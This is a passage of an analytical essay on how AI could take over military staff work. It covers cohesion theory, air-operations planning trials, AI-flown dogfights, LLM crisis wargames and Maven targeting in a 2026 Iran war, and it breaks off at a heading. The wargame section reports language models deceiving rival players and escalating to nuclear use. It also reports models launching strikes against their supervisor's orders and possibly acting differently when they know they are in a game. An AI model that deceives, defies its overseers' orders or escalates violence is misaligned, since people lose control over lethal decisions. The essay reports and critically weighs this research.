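In the classic study of the subject, *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948), the sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz used interrogations of German prisoners and captured documents to find out why most German units fought on when the war was plainly lost. They concluded that an ordinary soldier fought mainly for his primary group, the few men he ate and slept beside, as long as the group gave him affection and respect and its leaders looked after him. Political conviction mattered less for most men, although a hard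 core of committed Nazis, perhaps 10–15% of enlisted men, helped hold many groups together. Allied leaflets attacking Nazi ideology had little effect. Men surrendered more readily when their unit had broken up or lost contact with its leaders, or when they had never fitted in.

The historian Omer Bartov attacked this account in *Hitler's Army* (1991). Most German soldiers fought on the Eastern Front, where losses were so heavy that small groups seldom lasted long, yet the army held together. Bartov instead attributes its cohesion to Nazi indoctrination and savage discipline. The German army executed around 15,000 of its own men in the Second World War, compared with 48 in the First. The evidence in the 1948 study is also biased, because prisoners talking to their captors had good reason to play down their politics. Even so, most of the prisoners the Allies surveyed expressed trust in Hitler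 until the last months of the war.

Other critics question the importance of affection. MacCoun, Kier and Belkin (2006) distinguish social cohesion, where group members like one another, from task cohesion, where they are committed to the same goal. In their reading of the research, good performance is associated with task cohesion rather than social cohesion. Close friends can also agree to avoid danger.

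If Shils and Janowitz are right, an AI staff could help somewhat by keeping groups of soldiers together, getting hot food to them and sending replacements early enough to make friends before a battle. If Bartov is right, the AI would have to persuade or frighten people. It might well be able to do that, but few armies would consider it staff work. Either way, AI would probably help most by reducing the number of soldiers needed near the front.

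### Prediction and judgment

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay offer the best-known reason to think that AI will make people more important in war. Their model divides a decision into four parts. Suppose one of the brigade's drones films a covered lorry. The film is *data*. *Prediction* is filling in missing information, such as whether the lorry carries fuel or food. It includes recognising images and translating texts as well as forecasting. *Judgment* is deciding how good or bad each possible result would be. *Action* is carrying out the choice, here by launching a second drone or leaving the lorry alone.

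Machine learning makes prediction cheaper. When a good becomes cheaper, its complements usually become more valuable, as cheaper bread raises demand for butter. Data and judgment are complements of prediction, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armies to need more of both.

A small calculation shows how this works. Half the lorries on the road carry fuel and half carry food, and nobody can tell them apart by eye. Destroying a given kind of cargo is worth +10 points if it mainly hurts the enemy army and −14 if it mainly hurts the town. Until somebody thinks it through, each kind is equally likely to be worth +10 or −14, independently of the other. The table gives the average gain per lorry from the best available policy:

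| | Nobody has judged the payoffs | Somebody has judged them |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo unknown | 0 | 2.5 |
| Cargo predicted perfectly | 0 | 5 |

Without judgment, a strike on either cargo is worth −2 points on average, so the brigade holds its fire, and software that identifies the cargo adds nothing. With judgment but no prediction, the brigade strikes only if both cargoes are worth hitting, which happens a quarter of the time. With judgment and perfect prediction, it strikes every lorry worth hitting and no others. Perfect prediction therefore doubles the value of judgment, from 2.5 points to 5.

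How much AI helps then depends on the task. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, an earlier version of the argument, distinguish four combinations:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear judgment | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

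They expect military operations to combine poor data with difficult judgment much more often than business does. If a commander can specify in advance what to do in every case, automation concentrates authority at the top. Where circumstances vary too much for that, junior soldiers have to make more judgments, which is consistent with RAND's case for mission command. Enemies will also try to spoil the data or change the problem the machine has learned to solve. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* adds that armies which rely on AI will tend to become more complex.

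This model describes the AI of a few years ago better than the AI of today. In a later article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay calls judgment "a consummately human task". He argues that a weather forecast isn't enough to determine whether you should carry an umbrella, because that also depends on how much you mind getting wet. But a language model with information about your habits can make a good guess. Similarly, a language model given the brigade commander's orders and past decisions could estimate the values of +10 and −14. Judgment would then be partly a prediction of what the commander would say, so AI would make it easier to obtain as well.

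Lindsay also compares war with eight conditions for successful automation, drawn from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and finds that it meets few of them. Current models have made at least three less restrictive. They can often do a task without a large set of matched examples, and they can work through long chains of reasoning that require background knowledge. They can also explain a recommendation, although the explanation doesn't always reflect how they reached it. Other conditions remain hard to meet because goals in war are often disputed, feedback is unclear, the enemy keeps changing the problem, and much of the work is physical.

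Some of what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgment is also a matter of authority. If the defence minister wants to spare the town and the general wants the fuel destroyed, an AI might predict both preferences perfectly and propose a good compromise, but someone still needs the authority to choose. A government could give an AI that authority, but the AI would not gain it just by being more intelligent. So their model still explains why planning and intelligence work need data and clear aims, but it no longer shows that people must make most of the judgments.

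### Why armies adopt new methods slowly

Even an army that wants AI has to fit it into its existing habits. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that how fast an innovation spreads depends on how much money it requires and how much an organisation has to change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Rich states adopt an innovation when money is the main obstacle, but young and flexible organisations, even poor ones, have the advantage when the main obstacle is reorganisation. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of money and reorganisation. Britain pioneered them, but the United States and Japan worked out how to build a fleet around them, and very few navies have managed it since. Suicide bombing costs little and spread quickly among newer militant groups, while older ones with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not take it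 up.

AI may be better compared to electricity than to a single weapon. In *Engines of Power*, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe treat both as general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use and keep improving. They argue that such technologies affect armies broadly but late, and largely through the civilian economy. Electricity reached armies over several decades, through radios, searchlights, ship controls and the factories that made their weapons. On this view, a country with many competent AI engineers throughout its industry gains more than one with the best model. Their argument is a reason not to expect a sudden decisive advantage, unless AI can do much of the work of spreading AI.

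In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, identifies eight barriers, using autonomous drones as his case. He drew on his own service and on interviews. The examples below are his. The last column is a rough assessment of what would happen if AI took over staff work such as planning, paperwork and coordination.

| Barrier | Example | If AI did the staff work |
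|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that run on small devices do about 30% worse than their laboratory versions | Little direct effect |
| Cultural inertia | The Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test | Little effect |
| Bureaucracy | Two separate offices managed the aircraft and the munition of one small drone | Much less paperwork, but the same divided authority |
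| Politics | Congressional committees repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Almost no effect |
| Industry | One manufacturer says that building drones in America costs 100 times as much, because of limits on Chinese parts | Better purchasing, but few extra parts |
| Testing | A naval robot helicopter flew in 2013 but waited until 2019 for clearance | Faster analysis, but the same flights |
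| Integration | Drones, crewed aircraft and artillery must share the same airspace and radio frequencies | Probably the largest gain |
| Human oversight | Pilots waited five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s | Faster preparation, but someone still approves |

None of the eight would vanish. Integration would shrink most, because managing airspace, assigning frequencies, rewriting doctrine and connecting incompatible software are nearly all information work. Bureaucracy might also shrink a lot, if officials allowed it. The Biden administration promised that its Replicator programme would deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. Officials who worked on it blamed procedures that forced them to use the services' existing contracts and let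 a committee of the services choose the aircraft. AI could fill in the contracts faster, but the committee would still choose the aircraft.

Steckler's best example of cultural inertia is the Army's attempt to pair Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones. In Iraq in 2006, an experimental task force combined helicopters and drones flexibly, and the colonel in charge said mission success rose from 80% to as much as 95%. When the Army tried again from 2014, it treated the drone as an accessory for the helicopter pilot. The Shadow took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather the Apache could handle. Some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed, but the Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024 and kept the programme going until 2025.

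The company commanders knew that the drone was useless to them, but they had no safe way to report it in an organisation that promoted people for persistence and good news. Steckler's squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its dedication to the pairing. An AI that read only the official reports would have concluded that the programme was a success. One with access to maintenance logs and flight records might have noticed that the Shadows weren't flying, but this would have helped only if someone senior wanted to know. Steckler recommends anonymous channels for reporting failing equipment, which would cost very little and require no AI.

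Trust is also a barrier for the people who operate the systems. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because he wasn't sure how it would behave in combat. In a study of West Point cadets, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish this kind of premature distrust, called algorithm aversion, from automation bias, which is relying too much on a machine's recommendations. The captain, who had been given no training or doctrine for judging the update, may have been right to wait.

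Steckler thinks a total war against an equal opponent would remove most political and bureaucratic resistance early, and cultural resistance once losses mounted. Ukrainian leaders at first dismissed small drones as low-tech, but changed their minds once the drones were needed at the front. Shortages of parts, the hardest technical problems and the difficulty of integrating new systems would remain. Automated staff work would help most with integration, so an army under that kind of pressure might gain much more from it than the same army in peacetime. Steckler doesn't want every barrier removed, though. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by nearly 74%, and he warns that soldiers given unreliable systems will either abandon them or be killed while using them.

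## Controlled trials of AI in planning, air combat and simulated crises

None of the armies described so far used AI for staff work. In several recent trials, AI has done staff work or flown aircraft, and some of these trials compare it with people doing the same job. Such a trial can hold the weapons and the enemy fixed and change only the thinking, so it comes closer to measuring the marginal return on thinking than budgets or battle records do. But it measures that return only on a problem that somebody has simplified and knows how to score.

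### Planning air operations

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has run a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each one, software companies and a team of military programmers have about two weeks to build planning tools for air battle managers, the people who tell aircraft where to go and what to attack. Most of the tools propose courses of action, which are options for carrying out a mission, each detailed enough for a commander to compare with others.

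Deb Henley, who writes for the Air Force wing that hosts the trials, described the first trial in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025). When something appeared on the battlefield, battle managers had to work out which actions, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it, were possible and permissible. They played one scenario with their usual tools, then similar ones with the new software. Because the runs with the software always came second, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

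The second experiment, in July 2025, compared how teams with and without software chose a weapon for each target. The third, that September, required complete courses of action, including fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. In May 2026 a larger trial, MASH, linked tools for all three tasks, so each program passed its output to the next.

| Trial | Task | People alone | With software | Quality of the options |
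|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Find possible actions | Time not published | One-seventh of the time | Similar error rates, three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Accuracy "on par" with people |
| DASH 3 | Build a full course of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97% workable for the best tool, 48% for people |
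| MASH | All three in sequence | 50–60 minutes per task | Five or six tasks in the same time | Not yet published |

The DASH 3 figures come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, and the DASH 2 speed figures come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The MASH row relies on one captain's account of his own team, which had by then practised for a week. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Apart from the roughly 20 problems in DASH 2, the official accounts don't give the number of runs.

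### Were the plans any good?

Accounts of the second experiment seem to contradict each other. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the software's options wouldn't have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example, a weapon with an infrared sensor that the software had chosen for a cloudy day. Days earlier, an Air Force press release had praised the same trial without mentioning such problems. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the software was as accurate as people.

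Both accounts can be true, because people also write plans that don't work. The Department of War said that 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. Such a tool could match a human staff even though 30% of its options were bad. Claude also pointed out that the programmers had only two weeks, which left no time to build in proper checks.

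The 97% from the third experiment comes from a different task and is the score of the best tool, whereas the 48% describes people in general. The Air Force published no such score for the other tools. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund said that the company behind this tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and reworded the written guidance so that its software could process them.

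He was equally frank about the human participants' disadvantages. The organisers had deliberately given them unfamiliar problems, with about 20 pages of new material and an hour to work under pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Many forgot or misremembered what they had read, which the software never did. The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so the organisers announced closed airfields and delays themselves. It is therefore unclear how often a tool in the third trial could have made the mistake Claude had described.

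Still, staff officers in a real war are tired, rushed and short of relevant experience, so a tool that can supply every missile's range could help them a lot. The comparison probably exaggerates the tool's advantage over a well-prepared staff more than its advantage over an overwhelmed one.

Writing options faster also speeds up planning by much less than the output figures might suggest. Two companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% of them are valid, a commander gets 210 good options and 90 bad ones per problem, and someone has to tell them apart. Suppose an officer needs two minutes to check each option. Finding a good one takes 1.4 checks on average, or about three minutes. A staff that writes an option every five minutes or so, with the same reliability and the same checks, needs between ten and eleven minutes. The software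 writes options 400 times faster, but the whole process is only about three and a half times faster because checking takes just as long, which is another example of Amdahl's law.

Errors can also build up from one planning step to the next. The Air Force divides making an executable plan into 13 steps, and DASH 3 tested one of them. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all 13 right only 67% of the time. People also make mistakes at every step, and a later step may catch an earlier error. MASH is therefore a more informative kind of trial than DASH 3, because it tests whether separately built tools work together. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, lists data exchange between rival companies' tools among MASH's main achievements but gives no error rate for the full sequence.

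Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools in DASH 3 was ready for operational use. A lieutenant who took part described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions", good enough as a starting point.

### Language models as planners

Outside the Air Force, researchers have built planners around large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. US Army researchers presented an early one, COA-GPT, in 2024. According to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), a commander gives it a mission as text or images, along with relevant doctrine, and it returns courses of action within seconds. Its developers tested it in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II.

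A language model that writes a plan in one go can assign a unit an objective it has no route to. To prevent such errors, *IFPV* (2026) divides the work among several AI agents, which turn the commander's aim into a sequence of actions and check it against fixed constraints. A simulated opponent then attacks the plan. In the developers' tests, mission success was 19.4% higher than for a single-step language model, and the average cost of an operation was 41.7% lower. Like the DASH trials, these results suggest that checking matters. They don't show whether the system would beat a human staff, because the comparison was with a simpler AI planner.

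*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) makes much larger claims. It describes models trained on 336 military publications and on historical campaigns. It reports that 47 senior strategists rated one model's scenarios 8.4 out of 10, and that the model followed doctrine 91% of the time, compared with 68% under manual review. It also says the model could cut strategic planning from 120–180 days to 45–72 days.

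These results need independent confirmation. Following doctrine is useful in a staff officer, but it doesn't guarantee victory, and an enemy who has read the manuals may easily predict a doctrinal plan. The developers also report 73% accuracy in geopolitical forecasts a year ahead. But the training data run to 2026 and the paper appeared in January of that year, so any one-year forecast that could already be checked was about events in the period the data cover. Unless the developers kept those events out of the training data, the model may have learned some of the answers in training.

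### Air combat

A dogfight is easier to score than a plan, because one aircraft shoots the other down. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams entered AI agents that flew simulated F-16s in close combat using only guns. The winning agent, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot wearing a virtual-reality headset in all five rounds.

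The simulator gave the agent the opponent's exact position, speed and direction at every moment, while the pilot had to judge these by eye. This makes a big difference to aiming. If shells take 0.7 seconds to arrive, a target crossing at 200 metres per second moves 140 metres before they do. A pilot who misjudges its speed by 10% misses by 14 metres, nearly the length of an F-16. The agent also took head-on shots, which American pilots avoid in training because of the risk of collision. So the five victories show that software could manoeuvre and shoot extremely well when it had exact data on its opponent and a collision would harm no one.

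DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 converted for experiments. AI agents flew it 21 times between December 2022 and September 2023. El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* reports that the X-62A met a crewed F-16 in mock dogfights, but DARPA didn't publish who won. In May 2024 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the aircraft. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that it manoeuvred at more than 550 miles per hour while pursuing a crewed jet.

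Even in a real aircraft, an AI pilot could still be given perfect information. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that test aircraft of this kind usually work with simulated sensor data, and that the target may exist only as a computer file. This lets engineers test one thing at a time, but real sensor data are incomplete and noisy.

Trials in 2025 and 2026 began to remove this simplification. In May and June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew an AI agent in a Gripen E fighter three times. The agent practised combat beyond visual range, where pilots shoot missiles at aircraft they can't see, and it signalled to the pilot when to fire. On the third flight the target was a real aircraft.

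In April 2026 the X-62A carried an infrared sensor, which detects the heat of other aircraft without giving away its own position. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an AI agent used the sensor's data to intercept a T-38 training jet 27 times over eight flights. Such a sensor measures direction well but distance poorly. An aircraft 10 kilometres away crossing at 100 metres per second moves across the sky at the same rate as one 20 kilometres away crossing at 200 metres per second. The agent therefore had to fly on uncertain information, as a human pilot does.

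The task was still limited, because the X-62A only had to reach a good position behind or near one target, with a safety pilot on board, and didn't have to survive an attack. Lockheed Martin doesn't say how many attempts failed, how hard the T-38 tried to escape, or how a human pilot would have done with the same sensor. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel programme that month, which tested software rules that stop an AI from exceeding limits its operators have set.

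DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a converted F-16 from the operational fleet, with a person supervising. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI now routinely flies mock dogfights within visual range and that DARPA's next goal is combat beyond that range. This will probably be harder to test well, because a long-range fight depends on deception, jamming and the other aircraft on each side, which a test can easily leave out.

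These flights leave little doubt that software can do much of the cognitive work of flying a fighter. They don't yet show how large its advantage over a good pilot is in a real aircraft, because nobody has published enough scored fights between the two. Crews also may not use the software, however capable it is. The War Zone mentions an earlier DARPA test in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help, because he was convinced it would endanger him.

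### Simulated crises

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how language models handle a head of government's decisions about how far to go in a crisis. In each run, a single model controlled eight imaginary nations, which dealt with one another for 14 turns. The nations could negotiate trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. The researchers ran each of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, ten times from each of three starting situations.

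According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated significantly at the start, and most occasionally resorted to violence or nuclear weapons, although peaceful actions remained more common than escalatory ones. The experiment had no human comparison group, so it couldn't show whether people would have behaved better under the same rules.

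In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts and a set of language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. People and models agreed on much of the general approach. But according to Payne's (2026) summary of the study in *AI Arms and Influence*, the models were significantly more aggressive, reacted strongly to how the researchers framed the scenario, and didn't distinguish meaningfully between different kinds of opponent.

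Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, thought such studies were too short to test reputation or learning, so he built a longer game. Two models lead rival nuclear powers loosely based on those of the Cold War. Each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts the opponent's next move, and then chooses a public signal and a private action, which need not match. Both sides choose at the same time from 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulates an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knows it was an accident.

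Payne used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which their makers have since superseded. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, which makes 21 games and 329 turns. The table gives the share of games that each model won against the others:

| Model | No deadline | With a deadline | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 67% |
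| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not given here | not given here | 33% |

Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 that had no deadline and lost all three that had one. If the two models were equally good in both conditions, a complete reversal in either direction would happen by chance about once in 32 tries. This suggests that the deadline may have mattered, but the scenarios also differed in other ways.

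Payne reports that the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against any use of nuclear weapons, did not stop the models from using them. Strategic nuclear attacks, those against the enemy's homeland, were rare but did occur. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. Under pressure, models sometimes reduced the violence, but none made a concession or withdrew.

The models also deceived each other, signalling peace while they prepared to attack. One wrote that its rival "may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit". Payne calls the deception spontaneous because nobody told the models to lie. However, the game has every player choose a signal and an action separately and prompts it to think about credibility, which makes bluffing an obvious option.

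### Bad judgment or good play?

The models might escalate in these games because they have poor judgment, because they are playing well under rules that reward escalation, or mostly because of how the prompt is worded. An army that wants AI advice would need to know which, because better rules or prompts would fix the last two more easily than the first.

The rules of Payne's tournament could explain much of the models' escalation. Every game produced a winner, 86% of them by knockout and the rest by which side had more status at the end. Suppose a model is about to lose when the deadline arrives, and a nuclear strike offers a 30% chance of victory and a 70% chance that both countries are destroyed. If only victory counts, with a score of 1, holding back is worth 0 and the strike is worth 0.3, so a competent player strikes. If victory instead scores +1, defeat −1 and mutual destruction −100,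 holding back is worth −1 and the strike about −70. A model that strikes under the first set of rules may therefore have understood the game perfectly. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but became a "calculated hawk" when it faced defeat at a deadline.

One weakness of this explanation is that people in war games also face no real consequences, yet they often hold back. In a 2018 article on American war games from the Cold War, the political scientist Reid Pauly found that senior officials and officers were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in a game. They played with a sense of what would be at stake in a real war. If the models didn't, that is a failure of judgment in an adviser, even if it helps them win. A fair test would have people play Payne's game under the same rules.

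*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites work in which rewording a crisis scenario, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. It also cites a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese than in English. The launch rate measured for such a model therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, whereas a president's view of nuclear war presumably wouldn't change with the language of the briefing.

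Payne found that newer models still escalate, which repeats the main finding of 2024 with a later generation of models and a very different game. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* also describes simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning didn't prevent this. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* is better designed to separate a stable tendency from an effect of wording. It runs each question repeatedly, shuffles the order of the answers, and adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios. It also covers arms control as well as escalation.

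At present, the second and third explanations probably account for much of the variation between studies and between Payne's two conditions. The best evidence of bad judgment is that the models never made a concession, although concessions were among their options and are common in real crises. But even this evidence is weak, because if each game counts as one observation, 21 games without a concession are compatible with models that would concede in up to about 13% of games.

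War games had these problems long before AI. In the US military's large Millennium Challenge exercise in 2002, a retired Marine general, Paul Van Riper, played the enemy and sank much of the American fleet with missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next, and the American side won. Experts often use war games to discover problems they hadn't thought of, and his attack served that purpose well. But the result depended on what the organisers allowed, which limits what it shows about who would win a real war.

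AI models can play a wargame thousands of times, which human players could not do, and this removes much of the luck from the results. Repetition doesn't correct errors in the game's design, so the results can be very precise even when the game doesn't resemble war. Models may also recognise that they are in a game and behave differently from how they would with real weapons.

### Scoring without an agreed aim

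The evaluators in the DASH trials could call a plan workable because everyone agreed on what it was supposed to do. One problem was to protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship. An evaluator can check whether the aircraft have enough fuel and the right jammers, but can't determine from the briefing how many aircraft to risk for the ship, or whether sending them could lead to a wider war. Those questions require what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgment, and an admiral and a foreign minister may answer them differently.

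The Air Force has started to move in this direction. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, about a later DASH experiment, Ohlund says participants now face ambiguous problems in which they have to weigh trade-offs and "there is no perfect answer". The article doesn't report speeds or the share of plans that were workable. Speed would still be easy to measure on such problems, but a workable share like 97% would mean much less, because one commander could approve a plan that another with different priorities would reject. Researchers could instead test whether AI correctly predicts the consequences of each option, which would be useful to both commanders.

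Payne's game avoids this difficulty by using status to decide any game that doesn't end in a knockout. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers disagreed about the goal as well as the means. Some wanted to remove only the Soviet missiles, while others also wanted to remove Fidel Castro. Kennedy got the missiles out by promising not to invade Cuba and secretly agreeing to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. A scorer who looked only at status might have marked him down for those concessions.

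## AI in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Recent wars show which tasks armies give to AI when mistakes have serious consequences, and how much work remains for people and machines. Unlike trials, they don't allow controlled comparisons. The fullest evidence comes from American targeting in the 2026 war with Iran, followed by Israeli targeting in Gaza and small drones in Ukraine. Most of the figures come from the armed forces that used the systems or the companies that sold them.

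### The kill chain step by step

American officers divide the kill chain into six steps. To attack a lorry carrying a ballistic missile, for example, someone has to notice it (find), identify it and establish exactly where it is (fix), keep it in view as it moves (track), decide whether to strike it and with what (target), hit it (engage), and check the damage (assess). Speed matters because the lorry may drive away. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired their Scud missiles and drove off before American forces could strike them, according to Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026).

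The main American software for this work is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to use software to analyse drone video. The table shows what happens to the lorry at each step of the chain. It relies mostly on *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research centre.

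| Step | What AI does | What people do | What remains physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Scans video and satellite images and draws a box around possible targets | Choose where to look and check the boxes | A drone or satellite has to be overhead |
| Fix | Puts images, radar and intercepted signals on one map | Confirm what the object is | Cloud, camouflage, the quality of the sensor |
| Track | Picks out the object in later images and looks for patterns over time | Decide whether it is worth a drone's time | Fuel and the number of drones |
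| Target | Ranks aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike | Review legality, weigh risks, approve | A suitable weapon has to be within range |
| Engage | Steers some weapons on their final approach | Give the order and fly most of the aircraft | The flight, the explosion, enemy defences |
| Assess | Gathers later images and helps to evaluate them | Judge whether the target still works | Another pass by a sensor, through smoke and rubble |

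AI has probably changed the finding step most. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that a single analyst would need 85 years to look through the images it collects in one day. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now get them within minutes, with possible targets already marked.

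People still have to check the marks, because many are false alarms when targets are rare. Suppose 100 launchers are hidden among 100,000 ordinary lorries, and software spots 95% of the launchers but mistakes 1% of the lorries for launchers. It marks 95 launchers and 1,000 lorries, so fewer than 9% of its marks are right. The software still saves analysts a lot of work, because they check 1,095 vehicles instead of 100,100.

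The fixing step used to involve a lot of copying. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that is literally true, automating the gathering could make the work at most about 33 times faster, by Amdahl's law. By 2024 the American command for the Middle East was feeding Maven data from 179 sources.

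Larger claims about speed are hard to interpret. An anonymous official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* credits computer vision with making targeting ten times faster and language models with making it another five times faster. A combined 50-fold increase is possible only if the steps that AI did not speed up took no more than 2% of the original time. If the whole process once took 24 hours, all legal reviews, approvals and the flight to the target would have to fit into about 29 minutes. The official must have meant only part of the process. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and also that coordinating targeting in the Middle East had gone from weeks to hours. He did not specify the start and end points of either measurement.

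### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted measure of Maven's productivity predates the Iran war. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, had matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which many officers consider the most efficient targeting cell in American history. The corps did this with about 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell had "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

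The 20 people took part in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell was fighting a war. The head counts may not be comparable either, because a cell can benefit from the work of people outside it. At least 21 software companies helped develop the system, and the figure of 20 apparently leaves out their engineers.

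Probasco based her account on interviews with people who had built, overseen or used Maven, and on one exercise her team attended. She didn't publish targets per hour or error rates, so readers can't tell what "matched" means. The ratio of 100 to 1 is probably too high, but even 10 to 1 would be a very large reduction in staff. That reduction would be for the same output, so it wouldn't show that the corps could destroy more.

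Army leaders wanted to use the saving to increase output, and hoped a unit could eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. In a cell of 20 people who each decide alone, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. The exercises also showed that such software needs maintenance. Soldiers noticed that one algorithm got worse when the weather changed, and developers had to improve it.

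### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The American part of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, lasted 38 days. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to American officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day | Origin of the figure |
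|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | more than 1,000 | CSIS and press reports |
| First four days | more than 2,000 | about 500 | Pentagon |
| After three weeks | not given | 300–500 | CSIS estimate |
| All 38 days | about 13,000 | about 342 | Stanley |

Al-Monitor (2026) reports the CSIS estimate for the later weeks. The four-day figure appeared in the *Financial Times*, according to Singh's *How AI is reshaping modern warfare*, and Stanley later repeated it under oath. The total comes from his remarks at a conference in May, quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). Journalists often report the total as 13,000 strikes or airstrikes, but Stanley's written statement counts targets, and a single target may require several bombs.

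These figures are consistent if the first day was exceptional. American forces struck about as many targets in the first 24 hours as in the next three days combined, and then averaged a little over 320 a day. Planners had presumably prepared many of the first day's targets long in advance. A former official told the *Financial Times* that one building hit that day, a school in Minab, may have been on target lists for years.

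Some officials and commentators have described the opening pace as if it had lasted. AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* quotes Stanley telling a conference that American forces had been "executing more than 1,000 a day, I mean 13,000 in 38 days". In CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, the retired admiral Mark Montgomery estimated in March that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. By CSIS's count, it was soon striking half that number or fewer.

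### What the language models did

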